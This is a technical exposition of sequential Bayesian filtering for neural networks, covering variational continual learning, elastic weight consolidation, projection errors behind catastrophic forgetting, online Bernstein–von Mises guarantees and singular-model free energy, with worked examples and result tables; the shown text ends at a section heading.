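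A tracker has to stay uncertain about a target that keeps moving, so this isn't an error in the filter. Sarkar, Mandal and Wells (2026) prove in *Minimax Optimality of Shampoo for Nonstationary Stochastic Optimization* that when Shampoo tracks a best parameter that moves over T steps, its average squared error falls in proportion to (D/T)^(1/3), where D is the sum of the parameter's squared movements. No algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case. Like a Kalman filter, Shampoo should average over more gradients when noise dominates and over fewer when drift dominates. *Adapt or Forget* (2026) studies the corresponding trade-offs for Adam and SGD. The guarantee for Shampoo concerns the error of a point estimate, and it assumes that the loss is strongly curved in every direction around a unique optimum, which is not true of a singular network.

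Aitchison's drift exists because the other weights are still training, so it should fade as they settle, and η should go to zero. With η = 0, the shrinkage disappears and the AdaBayes precision becomes 1/σ² plus the sum of all squared gradients. This is a diagonal filter with no forgetting, and its variance at least roughly approximates a posterior variance. It no longer resembles Adam, because it divides by the sum of squared gradients rather than by a square root. Lowering Adam's learning rate during training makes its steps smaller but keeps the square root.

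## What happens when an approximate posterior is passed from task to task?

Continual learning trains one model on a series of tasks without returning to the data from earlier ones. For example, a network might first learn to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart, then 2 and 3, and so on. A network trained this way with SGD usually loses its earlier skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. An exact Bayesian filter would keep all the evidence from earlier tasks in its posterior, but an approximate one loses some, and the loss is easy to measure as a drop in accuracy on old tasks.

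### Variational continual learning

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Variational Continual Learning*, apply the variational update to whole tasks instead of single examples. They multiply the previous approximate posterior, qₜ₋₁, by the likelihood of the new task's dataset Dₜ, and project the result onto a tractable family Q:

qₜ = the q in Q that minimises KL( q ‖ qₜ₋₁(θ) · p(Dₜ | θ) / Zₜ )

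The constant Zₜ makes the total probability one and doesn't affect which distribution in Q is chosen. The starting distribution q₀ is the prior. If Q contained the exact posterior at every step, this recursion would give the full posterior. Nguyen and colleagues use diagonal Gaussians for Q, so the recursion gives only an approximation.

An equivalent objective, which is easier to compute, is the expected loss on Dₜ under q plus KL(q‖qₜ₋₁). For diagonal Gaussians the second term has a closed form. Each weight contributes

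log(σ′/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ′)²)/(2σ′²) − ½

where μ and σ are the weight's new mean and standard deviation, and μ′ and σ′ are the old ones. Moving a mean by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the objective if σ′ is 0.1, but only 0.005 if σ′ is 1. Weights that earlier tasks determined precisely therefore stay almost fixed, while the others remain free to learn the new task. The expected loss has no closed form, so the algorithm estimates it from random draws of the weights.

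Nguyen and colleagues minimise this objective with Adam, making 100 or 120 passes over each task's data in their classification experiments. The extra passes don't count the data more than once, because the KL term's reference stays fixed at qₜ₋₁ and the likelihood of Dₜ appears once in the objective. In Singhal and Wu's early EKF training, by contrast, every sweep added precision. Nguyen and colleagues' method projects only once per task, whereas a one-pass filter projects after every example.

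Repeated projections could accumulate errors, so Nguyen and colleagues keep a coreset, a small set of examples from each task. The algorithm leaves these examples out of the posterior it passes on. Before making predictions, it updates a copy of that posterior on the coreset, then discards the copy. When an example drops out of the coreset, the algorithm updates the passed-on posterior on it, so each example still counts once.

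### The original results

The main benchmarks used the handwritten digits of MNIST. In permuted MNIST, each of ten tasks scrambles the pixels of every image in its own fixed way. In split MNIST, the five tasks are to distinguish 0 from 1, 2 from 3, and so on. Split notMNIST does the same with pairs of letters in varied fonts. The table gives the average test accuracy, in percent, over all tasks after training on the last one.

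| Method | Permuted MNIST | Split MNIST | Split notMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational continual learning | 90 | 97.0 | 92 |
| The same with a coreset | 93 | 98.4 | 96 |
| Synaptic intelligence | 86 | 98.9 | 94 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 84 | 63.1 | 71 |
| Diagonal Laplace | 82 | 61.2 | 63 |

The last three methods penalise changes to important weights. Synaptic intelligence estimates a weight's importance from how the gradient and the weight changed during training. Nguyen and colleagues tuned the strength of the penalties for each benchmark. The variational objective had no penalty strength to tune, and its results were among the best at the time.

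Later work showed that these benchmarks were too easy. In the split benchmarks, the network had a separate output layer, or head, for each task, and the tester chose which one to use. A network with one shared head has to choose among all ten digits. In the survey *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning*, Adel (2025) gives the example of a learner that sees 1 and 2 in its first task and 7 and 8 in its second. With a shared head, it must distinguish 1 from 7, although no task included both.

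Farquhar (2022), in *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, repeated split MNIST with one shared head. Without a coreset, variational continual learning forgot the old tasks completely. Its average accuracy was about 100% after one task, 50% after two and 33% after three, which is what a model scores if it gets only the latest task right. Elastic weight consolidation did the same. Variational continual learning did well with a coreset of 40 examples per task, but so did a version that restarted from the original prior for every task, passing on no posterior. In that setting, the coreset alone explained the good performance.

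Farquhar also argues that permuted MNIST makes these methods look better than they are. The scrambled images don't resemble anything the network has seen, so its first predictions on a new task are uncertain, with an average entropy of 0.45 compared with 0.003 on split MNIST. On more natural tasks, the network starts by making confident mistakes, which produce large gradients. These overwhelm the KL term early in training and push the weights away from the old solution.

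His further claim, that separate heads break the Bayesian recursion, is weaker. If the task's identity is part of the input, a network with several heads is a single model, and exact updating would still give its full posterior. But the prediction problem is then easier, because the model does not have to infer which task an image came from.

### Elastic weight consolidation and online Laplace

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, keeps one setting of the weights and a diagonal matrix of importances. The same recursion, with a different Gaussian, explains where its penalty comes from. After task t − 1, let the Gaussian have mean θₜ₋₁ and precision matrix Λₜ₋₁. The most probable weights after the next task minimise

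(loss on Dₜ) + (c/2) · (θ − θₜ₋₁)ᵀ Λₜ₋₁ (θ − θₜ₋₁)

with c = 1. Laplace's approximation places a Gaussian at this minimum, θₜ, and uses the curvature there as its precision:

Λₜ = Λₜ₋₁ + Φₜ

where Φₜ is the curvature of the total loss on Dₜ at θₜ. Researchers call this recursion Laplace propagation or online Laplace. Like variational continual learning, it multiplies the old Gaussian by the new likelihood and then projects, but it fits the new Gaussian to the peak instead of minimising a KL divergence. EWC keeps only the diagonal of Φₜ and estimates it from squared gradients for the observed labels, the shortcut that gives a biased Fisher matrix.

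The one-weight logistic model, after its single example with input 2 and label 1, shows how the Gaussians differ.

| Method | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| EKF | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Online Laplace | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Best variational Gaussian | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Exact posterior | 0.61 | 0.63 |

Unlike the EKF, online Laplace finds the posterior's peak and measures the curvature there. The variational Gaussian averages over the whole posterior, so it takes skew into account. Nguyen and colleagues note that the variational and Laplace solutions coincide in a linear model with Gaussian noise, even if both are diagonal.

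EWC departs from this recursion in two ways. First, users tune the strength c, although Bayes' rule requires c = 1 when Φₜ sums over all of a task's examples. Any other value gives old data more or less weight than new data. Second, from the third task on, the original EWC adds a separate penalty for each old task, centred on the weights the network had after that task. Ferenc Huszár objected in 2017 and 2018 that this counts early tasks twice.

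A one-weight example shows the error. Suppose each task contributes a single observation with noise variance 1, the prior is flat, and the observations are 2, 4 and 3. The estimate is 2 after the first task and 3, the average of 2 and 4, after the second. The correct penalty for the third task has precision 2 and is centred at 3. Combined with the new observation, it gives 3, the average of all three observations. EWC instead uses two penalties of precision 1, centred at 2 and 3, which give an estimate of (2 + 3 + 3)/3 = 2.67. The first observation affects both centres, because the estimate of 3 already included it. The three observations therefore get weights of 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3 instead of 1/3 each.

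The correction keeps a single penalty, centred on the latest weights, whose precision is the sum of all the Φ matrices. It also avoids storing old weight settings. Kirkpatrick and colleagues replied that their penalty was empirically valid, and Nguyen and colleagues agree that the separate penalties may slightly improve performance. A method that forgets too much can gain from overweighting old tasks, so a small gain in accuracy doesn't mean that EWC's penalty approximates the posterior better.

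### How one projection causes forgetting

Correcting the penalty doesn't remove the projection error. Consider a model with two weights, each with a Gaussian prior of mean 0 and variance 1. Task 1 provides ten measurements of w₁ + w₂ that average 2, and Task 2 provides ten measurements of w₁ alone that also average 2. The noise in each measurement has variance 1. The weights w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 0 fit both averages exactly.

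After task 1, the exact posterior mean is 0.95 for each weight, and a diagonal Gaussian that minimises the KL divergence has the same mean. The exact posterior also has a strong negative correlation between the weights, so w₂ tends to be smaller when w₁ is larger. The diagonal Gaussian drops this correlation and gives each weight a precision of 11. As a result, raising w₁ during task 2 does not cause the diagonal filter to lower w₂.

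| Posterior after both tasks | w₁ (data: 2) | w₂ | w₁ + w₂ (data: 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1.83 | 0.15 | 1.98 |
| Diagonal, passed from task 1 | 1.45 | 0.95 | 2.40 |

The diagonal filter has forgotten part of task 1 and has also learned task 2 less well, because its small variance for w₁ limits how far the new evidence moves the estimate. More data does not help, since the sum ends at 2.49 even with 100 measurements per task. The error comes from using a projected posterior as the next prior. A single diagonal projection after both tasks would have kept the exact mean.

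Further tasks compound the error, because each update treats the previous Gaussian as if it were exact. Melo, Abate and Gal (2024), in *Temporal-Difference Variational Continual Learning*, note that the error from a single poor projection is passed on in full. In networks, the optimisation adds further errors. Farquhar observes that random draws from a wide Gaussian over many weights lie far from its mean and from one another, which makes gradient estimates noisy. Nguyen and colleagues start training with very small variances and means fitted beforehand. Farquhar describes such choices as ways to keep the variances low, which usually leave the objective above its minimum. The Gaussian passed to the next task may therefore not even be the best one in its family.

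### Passing on Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples

If diagonal Gaussians cause the forgetting, a more accurate posterior should prevent it. *On Sequential Bayesian Inference for Continual Learning* (Kessler, Cobb and colleagues, 2023) tests this with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a sampling method that uses gradients to move through parameter space. Given enough time, HMC draws samples from the exact posterior, and researchers treat it as the gold standard for small networks.

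HMC needs a prior density that it can evaluate and differentiate at any point, which a set of samples doesn't provide. After each task, Kessler and colleagues therefore fitted a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of several Gaussians, to the samples and used it as the prior for the next task.

The network had two layers and 10 hidden units. It learned five tasks in sequence, each of which was to classify points in a plane as circles or squares. The first prior gave each weight a variance of 0.1. For each task, 20 chains ran for 1,000 steps to settle and then for 10,000 more to collect samples. Kessler and colleagues chose the number of Gaussians by how well the mixture fit held-out samples, and repeated the experiment with 10 random seeds.

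The same network reached 100% test accuracy when it trained on all five tasks together, but it forgot the earlier tasks when it trained on them in sequence. In sequence, it did little better than variational continual learning with one shared head and worse than the version with separate heads. A second set of toy tasks gave similar results.

Exact Bayesian updating would have reproduced the posterior for all the data, so these results don't count against it. The mixture is an approximation, so from the second task onwards HMC samples accurately from a posterior with a slightly wrong prior. Kessler and colleagues say this and blame the forgetting on the mixture, which removes probability from regions of parameter space that the next task needs.

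Their checks on the mixture could not have detected this. Weights drawn from it classified the current task as well as the HMC samples did, but such draws test only where the posterior has most of its probability. The weights that also solve the next task may lie in a region that the first task made improbable but not impossible. If that region is five standard deviations out in a single direction, 200,000 independent samples would include a point there only about once in 17 attempts, so the fitted density there is an extrapolation. The next likelihood can multiply that density, and the extrapolation error with it, by an enormous factor.

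The experiment therefore supports the narrower conclusion that a posterior can predict past data accurately and still be a poor prior. It also makes the diagonal Gaussian less likely to be the only cause of the failure, because a richer density also failed in a tiny network. Kessler and colleagues tried normalizing flows, a more flexible family of densities, but found them too unstable to use.

### Misspecification and unequal task sizes

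Kessler and colleagues identify two other possible causes of forgetting, and they demonstrate them in separate calculations, not in the HMC experiment.

The first is misspecification, where no parameter setting fits all the data. Their example is a running mean, for which Bayesian updating is exact. The first 110 observations come from a Gaussian with mean −1, and the next 110 from a Gaussian with mean 1. The posterior ends near 0, which fits neither task. If the first task has 20 observations and the second has 200, the second task dominates and the posterior ends near 0.82.

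The filter has correctly computed the full posterior of a model that assumes a single mean, and this posterior would be the same if the observations had arrived in random order. The poor score comes from testing the model on each task separately, with equal weight for each task.

The second cause is unequal task sizes in a neural network. Kessler and colleagues approximate the loss by a quadratic and let each weight's best value drift randomly, as Aitchison did when he derived Adam. They conclude that a large current task can outweigh the prior from earlier ones. This conclusion depends heavily on the drift assumption, which makes the filter discount old data. If the parameter were static and the model could fit every task, exact updating would keep the constraints from a small early task however large the later ones were.

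Their own proposal does not use a sequential posterior over network weights. A network maps each image to a point in a space of up to 128 dimensions, and a conjugate Bayesian model tracks the mean of each class's points. On split MNIST with one shared head, it reached 93.7% accuracy, against 33.0% for variational continual learning. The updates of the class means are exact for a fixed mapping, but gradient descent keeps changing the mapping. The method relies on 200 stored examples per task to keep old classes in place.

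### Spreading the error over several posteriors

Melo and colleagues try to limit compounding by using several earlier posteriors at once. With two of them, the algorithm maximises

E[log p(Dₜ | θ)] + ½ E[log p(Dₜ₋₁ | θ)] − ½ KL(q‖qₜ₋₁) − ½ KL(q‖qₜ₋₂)

where the expectations are over q. In general, each of the last n posteriors has a weight of 1/n, and the likelihood of the task i steps back has a weight of (n − i)/n. A second version gives recent posteriors more weight. The name comes from temporal-difference methods in reinforcement learning, which also combine estimates made at several different times.

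Melo and colleagues present the new objective as equivalent to the original. Their proof replaces qₜ₋₁ with qₜ₋₂ times the likelihood of Dₜ₋₁, which is valid only if the earlier projection was exact, and in that case there would be no error to reduce. The benefit must therefore come from how the two objectives differ, which is that the new one takes part of its evidence about task t − 1 from that task's stored examples instead of from a Gaussian.

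In the two-weight example, this objective moves the final estimate of the sum from 2.40 to 2.21 and the estimate of w₁ from 1.45 to 1.51. It repairs about half of the damage to task 1 and a small part of the damage to task 2.

Melo and colleagues tested two versions of their method on a harder permuted MNIST, with one shared head and limited storage for old examples. After ten tasks, the original variational method had an average accuracy of 78%, or 81% with a coreset, while the new versions reached 88% and 89%. On the first task, the new versions were still about 80% to 85% accurate, compared with 50% to 60% for the original method with and without a coreset. Maximum-likelihood training with stored examples averaged only 51%, so the replayed data alone doesn't explain the gain. On ten tasks from CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 66% to 71%.

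Using more old posteriors helped only up to a point and then hurt, and the method must store both old posteriors and old data. Adel's 2025 survey rules out access to old data for reasons of privacy, security and computation. On that strict definition, coresets and temporal-difference objectives relax the problem. For some regular models, the accumulated error provably stays small.

### Identically distributed data

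Some of these failures occur only when tasks change. With identically distributed data, there are no separate heads, no early task that a later, larger one can outweigh, and no new tasks that begin with confident mistakes. A misspecified model still settles on the best compromise, but that compromise also suits test data from the same source.

The projection error also occurs when the tasks are mixed, but it is smaller. Suppose the same twenty measurements in the two-weight example alternate between the sum and w₁, starting with the sum, and each equals 2. A diagonal filter that projects after every measurement ends with w₁ = 1.59 and w₂ = 0.58, so the sum is 2.17. This is closer to the exact answer than the task-by-task result, although the filter made twenty projections instead of two. In a mixed stream, each new measurement of the sum corrects the error that the previous measurement of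 w₁ caused. With separate tasks, these corrections stop when task 1 ends.

The correction is slow. Suppose the stream continues, and each measurement is equally likely to be of the sum or of w₁. For large t, the diagonal filter's mean moves by about 1/t times the gradient, scaled by the diagonal of the Fisher matrix. This step is too small in the direction where w₁ rises and w₂ falls, so the error shrinks in proportion to t^(−0.29) instead of t^(−0.5). Ten times as much data reduces the excess loss per example by a factor of about 4, compared with 10 for the exact posterior. The filter's cumulative excess loss grows roughly like t^0.41, which is faster than any multiple of log t. In this regular two-weight model, the filter's mean does converge to the right answer, but the free-energy formula doesn't describe its convergence.

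## When does a one-pass Gaussian posterior provably match the full posterior?

A filter that keeps the full covariance matrix avoids the projection errors of a diagonal one. But it still approximates each new likelihood with a Gaussian, and the errors could build up over a long stream. For regular models, several results bound this build-up. They depend on the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, because a Gaussian can match the full posterior only if that posterior is itself nearly Gaussian.

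### The Bernstein–von Mises theorem

Suppose the data come from a regular model with true parameter θ*, and the prior density is positive and continuous at θ*. After t independent examples, let θ̂ₜ be the maximum-likelihood estimate and Fₜ the total curvature of the loss at θ*, which is about t times the Fisher matrix of one example. By the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, the total variation distance between the full posterior and a Gaussian with mean θ̂ₜ and covariance Fₜ⁻¹ tends to zero as t grows. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set.

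In the running-mean example, the prior matters less as observations accumulate. If 100 observations average 3, the posterior mean is 300/101 = 2.97, while the maximum-likelihood estimate is 3. The gap is about 0.3 posterior standard deviations, so the total variation distance between the Gaussians centered at these two values is 0.12. After 10,000 observations with the same average, the distance is 0.012.

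*Gaussian Approximations for Probability Measures on Rᵈ* (2016) explains that the theorem makes Bayesian credible sets asymptotically equivalent to frequentist confidence intervals. For large t, a set with 95% posterior probability also contains the true parameter in about 95% of repeated datasets.

Under the theorem, an online filter's estimate also has to approach the maximum-likelihood estimate faster than either of them approaches the true parameter θ*. The posterior's standard deviation shrinks like 1/√t, so an estimate that stays half a standard deviation from the posterior mean still converges to θ*, but the total variation distance between the filter and the posterior stays at about 0.2.

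### Opper's asymptotic argument

*Online versus Off-line Learning from Random Examples* (Opper, 1996) proposed learning from a stream by repeatedly fitting a Gaussian to the posterior. This method has the same asymptotic error rate as the best batch algorithms if the learner's model contains the rule that generates the data and the rule's probabilities vary smoothly with its parameters. A later chapter, *A Bayesian approach to on-line learning* (1999), describes the method as asymptotically efficient, meaning that for large t its estimation error has the smallest variance a well-behaved estimator can achieve.

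A calculation with one weight shows why this is plausible. Near θ*, let the loss have constant curvature J. The gradient on example t is then J(θₜ₋₁ − θ*) − ξₜ, where the noise ξₜ has variance J. A filter with precision tJ takes the step θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − gₜ/(tJ). Subtracting θ* and multiplying by t gives

t(θₜ − θ*) = (t − 1)(θₜ₋₁ − θ*) + ξₜ/J

The error θₜ − θ* is therefore the average of t noise terms, each with variance 1/J. Its variance is 1/(tJ), the same as that of the maximum-likelihood estimate.

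The calculation assumes that the filter is already close enough to θ* for the curvature to be constant. It doesn't cover how the filter gets there or whether errors from the early steps fade quickly enough.

### Large mini-batches

Lee, Choi and Chae address the accumulated error in *Online Bernstein-von Mises theorem*. They split N examples into T mini-batches of size n and make a variational update with a full-covariance Gaussian after each one. They assume that the model is correct and that its log-likelihood is concave, with curvature that grows in proportion to n in every direction within a fixed distance of θ*.

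With probability at least 1 − 3/n, the total variation distance between this sequential posterior and the full posterior is then at most a constant times √(p*³/n) after every mini-batch, where p* is the largest of the number of parameters p, log n and log T. For a fixed p, the distance goes to zero if n is much larger than (log N)⁴. If p grows as a power of N, it goes to zero if n is much larger than p³.

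The fixed-p requirement, which Lee, Choi and Chae call very small, is small only asymptotically. For a million examples, (log N)⁴ is about 36,000. They expect that a sharper proof could replace p³ with p², as they already do for an algorithm that uses Laplace's approximation instead.

The bound improves with larger mini-batches but not with more of them. The s-th projection can change the filter's precision by a fraction of about p/(s√n), when that precision represents ns examples. Each projection can therefore add or remove about p√n examples' worth of precision. If all these errors had the same sign, the precision after t mini-batches would be off by a fraction of about p/√n, whatever t is. At n = 1 the bound is above 1, so it gives no information.

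Their simulation tested small mini-batches on 1,000 fair coin flips, modeled as logistic regression with one weight whose true value is 0. The table shows 95% intervals over 500 repetitions.

| Method | Coverage of the true value | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Batch maximum likelihood | 94.4% | 0.248 |
| Mini-batches of 1 | 98.6% | 0.398 |
| Mini-batches of 2 | 97.4% | 0.301 |
| Mini-batches of 10 | 94.2% | 0.253 |
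| Mini-batches of 50 | 93.8% | 0.248 |

With mini-batches of one example, the estimates still converged to 0, but they became less accurate relative to maximum likelihood as the stream continued. Lee, Choi and Chae conjectured from this that their theorem fails at this batch size.

However, the numerical search, rather than the projection, probably made those intervals so long. The best variational Gaussian adds the expected curvature of each example to the precision, and for a weight near 0 that curvature is close to 0.25. After 1,000 examples the precision should be near 250, which gives an interval of length 0.25 for any mini-batch size. A length of 0.398 corresponds to a precision of only 97. The search used 1,000 random draws to estimate each expectation and, late in the stream, had to detect changes in precision of about 0.1%. The simulation is therefore weak evidence for the conjecture.

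### One example at a time

Lee and colleagues prove a theorem for single examples with a modified algorithm. They replace the loss on each example with its second-order Taylor expansion around the previous mean, which gives the variational update a closed form:

Ωₜ = Ωₜ₋₁ + Hₜ

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − Ωₜ⁻¹gₜ

where gₜ and Hₜ are the gradient and the curvature matrix of the loss at θₜ₋₁, and Ωₜ is the precision. In logistic regression, and in Poisson regression, which models counts with mean exp(xᵀθ), Hₜ equals the Fisher matrix for that input. The update is then exactly the extended Kalman filter for a static parameter, so the theorem also covers online natural gradient with a learning rate of 1/(t + 1).

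For the first t₀ examples, the algorithm finds the peak of the full posterior by batch optimisation and sets the precision to the curvature there. It uses this update only for later examples, which it processes in a single pass.

This warm start is needed because the update is a stochastic version of Newton's method, which can diverge from a bad starting point. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with f(x) = √(x² + 1), whose minimum is at 0. Its slope is x/√(x² + 1) and its curvature is 1/(x² + 1)^(3/2), so a Newton step moves x to

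x − x(x² + 1) = −x³

Starting from 0.9, the iterates are −0.73, 0.39, −0.06 and 0.0002. Starting from 1.1, they are −1.33, 2.36, −13.1 and about 2,250. Away from the minimum the curvature falls towards zero while the size of the slope rises towards 1, so the steps overshoot.

A filter's accumulated precision limits such overshooting, but a bad start can also make the precision wrong. Take Poisson regression with one weight, input 1 and a true weight of 0, so that the counts average 1. Let the prior have mean 2 and variance 1. At θ = 2 the predicted count and the curvature are both 7.4, although an example at the true weight contributes a curvature of only 1. If the first three counts are all 1, the filter ends at 0.91 with precision 14.6, about 3.5 standard deviations from the truth. The full posterior peaks at 0.42 with precision 5.6, one standard deviation from the truth. This error is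 much smaller in logistic regression, where the curvature can't exceed 0.25 for an input of 1.

### How the proof uses its assumptions

The proof tracks Vₜ = (θₜ − θ*)ᵀΩₜ(θₜ − θ*), the squared error of the estimate measured against the filter's own uncertainty. It shows that Vₜ grows no faster than p log t, using the inequality

Vₜ₊₁ ≤ Vₜ + c·t^(−3/2)·Vₜ^(3/2) + uₜ₊₁

The middle term comes from the quadratic approximation and the last one from noise in the data. Each assumption controls part of this inequality:

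- **Identifiability.** θ* is the unique minimiser of the expected loss on every example, and the prior precision is bounded.
- **Growing curvature.** Within a fixed radius r of θ*, the total curvature after t examples is at least a constant times t in every direction. The filter's steps therefore shrink like 1/t.
- **Smoothness.** Within the same radius, the curvature of each example's loss is bounded and changes gradually. This gives the middle term its factor t^(−3/2).
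- **Limited fluctuations.** The sum of the terms uₜ grows no faster than p log t.
- **Warm start.** t₀ is at least M(p log p + x), where M is a large unspecified constant and x sets the confidence level. The batch estimate is then inside the radius, and the middle terms add up to little, because the sum of t^(−3/2) from t₀ onwards is about 2/√t₀.

The fluctuation assumption has two parts. First, the running estimates must not predict the data much better than θ* does. This holds for any correct model, because the ratio of their likelihood to that of θ* has an expected value of 1 at every step. The chance that the ratio ever exceeds eˣ is therefore at most e⁻ˣ. Second, the sum of gₜᵀΩₜ⁻¹gₜ must be limited. Each term is about p/t, so the sum is about p log t.

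Taken literally, the uniqueness condition fails even in Lee and colleagues' worked example, logistic regression. The expected loss at a single input x depends on the weights θ only through xᵀθ, so with two or more weights, many values of θ minimise it. The problem looks fixable, since the growing curvature already makes θ* unique for the stream as a whole.

The bound on Vₜ implies that θₜ is within a constant times √((p log t + x)/t) of θ*. That rate is nearly optimal, but it isn't enough for a small total variation distance, so the proof also compares θₜ with the maximum-likelihood estimate directly. The first minimises a sum of quadratic approximations and the second minimises the true loss. At θₜ, the gradient error of the approximation made at step s is at most of order ‖θₜ − θₛ₋₁‖², or about (p log s + x)/s. Adding these errors from t₀ to t gives at most about (p log t + x)·log(t/t₀).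 Dividing by √t converts the total into posterior standard deviations:

εₜ = log(t/t₀) · (p log t + x) / √t

The theorem bounds the total variation distance between the filter's Gaussian and the Bernstein–von Mises Gaussian by Kεₜ once t exceeds a constant multiple of t₀. K depends on the constants in the assumptions. The filter's distance to the full posterior is at most Kεₜ plus the classical Bernstein–von Mises error. Each of four conditions fails with probability at most e⁻ˣ, so for x = 5 the guarantee holds with probability at least 97%.

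### How small is the bound?

Lee and colleagues do not give a value for K. The table sets K = 1 and uses p = 10, x = 5 and t₀ = 29, the warm start they chose for ten parameters.

| Examples | Bound εₜ |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5.7 |
| 1 million | 1.5 |
| 100 million | 0.28 |
| 10 billion | 0.046 |

Total variation distance can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative until a little over three million examples. With K = 10 it would still be uninformative at 100 million. The logarithms account for most of the bound's size. In models such as logistic regression, the classical error for the full posterior is about p/√t up to a constant, or 0.01 at a million examples if the constant is ignored.

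The number of examples required also grows quickly with the number of parameters. With 1,000 parameters and the same rule for t₀, εₜ falls below 1 only at about 200 billion examples. K may also depend on p, because the conditions for logistic regression require every input vector to have bounded length, and a vector of p standard Gaussian entries has length about √p. Lee and colleagues conjecture that a better analysis could narrow this gap between one-pass and batch learning. They note that an earlier guarantee for confidence intervals from averaged SGD requires t to be much larger than p^7.984.

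### Simulations on regression models

With K = 1, the bound gives no information about streams shorter than about three million examples, so evidence for these must come from experiments. Lee and colleagues ran logistic and Poisson regressions with 1, 10 and 50 parameters on streams of 10,000 examples, 500 times each. For SGD they used the step size 0.5·t^(−0.501), which had performed well in tuning. They also tested averaged SGD, whose estimate is the mean of all its iterates.

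The warm-started filter estimated the parameters more accurately than SGD and averaged SGD in every dimension, and the gap was larger in higher dimensions. Giving SGD the same warm start did not close the gap.

They measured how often the 95% intervals for ten coefficients contained the true values. The inputs are uncorrelated in the independent design, while in the correlated design their variance is 100 times larger in some directions than in others. The table shows this coverage averaged over the ten coefficients.

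| Setting | Maximum likelihood | Filter, t₀ = 29 | Filter, no warm start | Averaged SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, independent | 95.2% | 95.3% | 95.4% | 90.7% |
| Logistic, correlated | 95.5% | 95.8% | 95.6% | 39.2% |
| Poisson, independent | 94.9% | 94.8% | 82.6% | 92.0% |
| Poisson, correlated | 95.6% | 95.6% | 88.5% | 38.7% |

The filter with a warm start matched maximum likelihood throughout, and its intervals were almost the same length. This is good evidence that its Gaussian was close to the right one after 10,000 examples, where the theoretical bound is 5.7. But coverage of single coefficients is a weaker test than total variation distance, and the coverage results only go up to ten parameters.

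Averaged SGD failed in the correlated design because its estimates were biased. Its intervals were about as long as the others but in the wrong place, and coverage was 0% for some coefficients and 100% for others. The step sizes add up to about 99 over the stream, and the logistic curvature is at most 0.0025 in the direction with the least variance, so SGD can remove only about a fifth of its initial error in that direction. The filter takes larger steps there because it divides by the accumulated curvature.

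Without a warm start, logistic regression did almost as well as with one, but Poisson regression gave less accurate estimates, and its intervals were slightly too short and covered the truth too rarely. The problem was worse when the initial estimate was further from the truth. A very short warm start was enough, since Poisson regression with ten parameters matched the accuracy of maximum likelihood once t₀ was about eight.

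### Do the assumptions hold for a neural network?

Even the two-weight network that predicts a·b·u breaks the central assumptions. Its minimiser isn't unique, and looking only at a small region around one good setting, such as (2, 3), doesn't help because a curve of equally good settings passes through that point. The expected curvature along this curve is zero, so the total curvature doesn't grow in proportion to t in every direction, however small the region. The warm-start condition also fails because the batch estimate has no single point to converge to. The Gaussian in the Bernstein–von Mises theorem doesn't exist because its covariance would be the inverse of a singular matrix.

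The update can also break down. At (2, 3), with input 1 and an observed output of 5, the loss's curvature matrix has rows (9, 7) and (7, 4). Its determinant is −13, so the example would reduce the filter's precision in one direction. The extended Kalman filter avoids this by using the Fisher matrix, which is never negative in any direction, but for a network this makes it a different algorithm from the one in the theorem.

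Some of the assumptions can hold for neural networks. Networks with smooth activation functions have smooth losses, and the running estimates can't predict much better than the truth if the network can represent the data source exactly. But real data rarely come from a network of the chosen architecture. Scale would be an obstacle even in a regular model. With a million parameters and M = 1, the warm start would need batch optimisation over about 14 million examples, and the bound would be uninformative until well after a trillion examples.

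The theorem therefore doesn't apply to neural networks as a whole. Its conclusion could still hold for them, because Lee and colleagues prove that the assumptions are sufficient but not that any of them is necessary. The theorem can apply to the last layer of a two-class classifier if all other layers are frozen, because training that layer is then logistic regression on fixed features. The one-pass guarantee holds in this case if the features are bounded and vary in every direction, and if some setting of the last layer gives the correct label probabilities.

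## What happens to the filter when different weights give the same function?

The one-pass guarantee doesn't cover the two-weight network that predicts a·b·u, because the data determine only the product ab. But the network is small enough that we can easily compute its exact posterior and compare it with each kind of filter. Suppose that every input u is 1, so each observation is ab plus noise of variance 1, and that each weight has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1.

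### The exact free energy when the true product is 0

Let the true product be 0, and consider how far the free energy of n observations exceeds the total loss of the true function. This excess depends on the data only through their sum S, and the simplest case is S = 0. The likelihood of a setting (a, b), divided by the likelihood of the true function, is then exp(−na²b²/2). Averaging over a, with b fixed, gives 1/√(1 + nb²). Averaging that over b gives

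Z(n) = e^(1/(4n)) · K₀(1/(4n)) / √(2πn) ≈ (log n + 1.50) / √(2πn)

where K₀ is a modified Bessel function, which grows logarithmically as its argument goes to zero. The excess free energy is −log Z(n), or approximately

½ log n − log(log n + 1.50) + 0.92

This matches Watanabe's expansion with learning coefficient λ = ½ and multiplicity m = 2. Any other dataset of the same size lowers the excess by at most S²/(2n), which averages ½, so the data contribute only a bounded random term.

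In a regular model with two weights, where the data measure each weight directly, the corresponding excess is log(n + 1), so the coefficient of log n is 1.

| Examples | Excess free energy, product model | Excess free energy, regular model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.41 | 4.62 |
| 10,000 | 3.15 | 9.21 |
| 1 million | 5.10 | 13.82 |

The effect of the log log n term fades slowly. At a million examples, the excess still grows by only 0.43 per unit of log n, so a fit to the growth of the free energy would underestimate λ.

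Bhattacharya, Pati and Plummer (2020), in *Evidence bounds in singular models*, explain λ and m with elementary probability. Suppose the weights a and b have a uniform prior on the unit square and the expected excess loss is a²b². Then −log a² and −log b² each have an exponential distribution with rate ½, and their sum, −log a²b², has a gamma distribution with rate λ = ½ and shape m = 2. A third weight whose exponential had a higher rate would not affect the leading term, because the variables with the lowest rate determine how often the loss is tiny.

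### An extended Kalman filter at the origin

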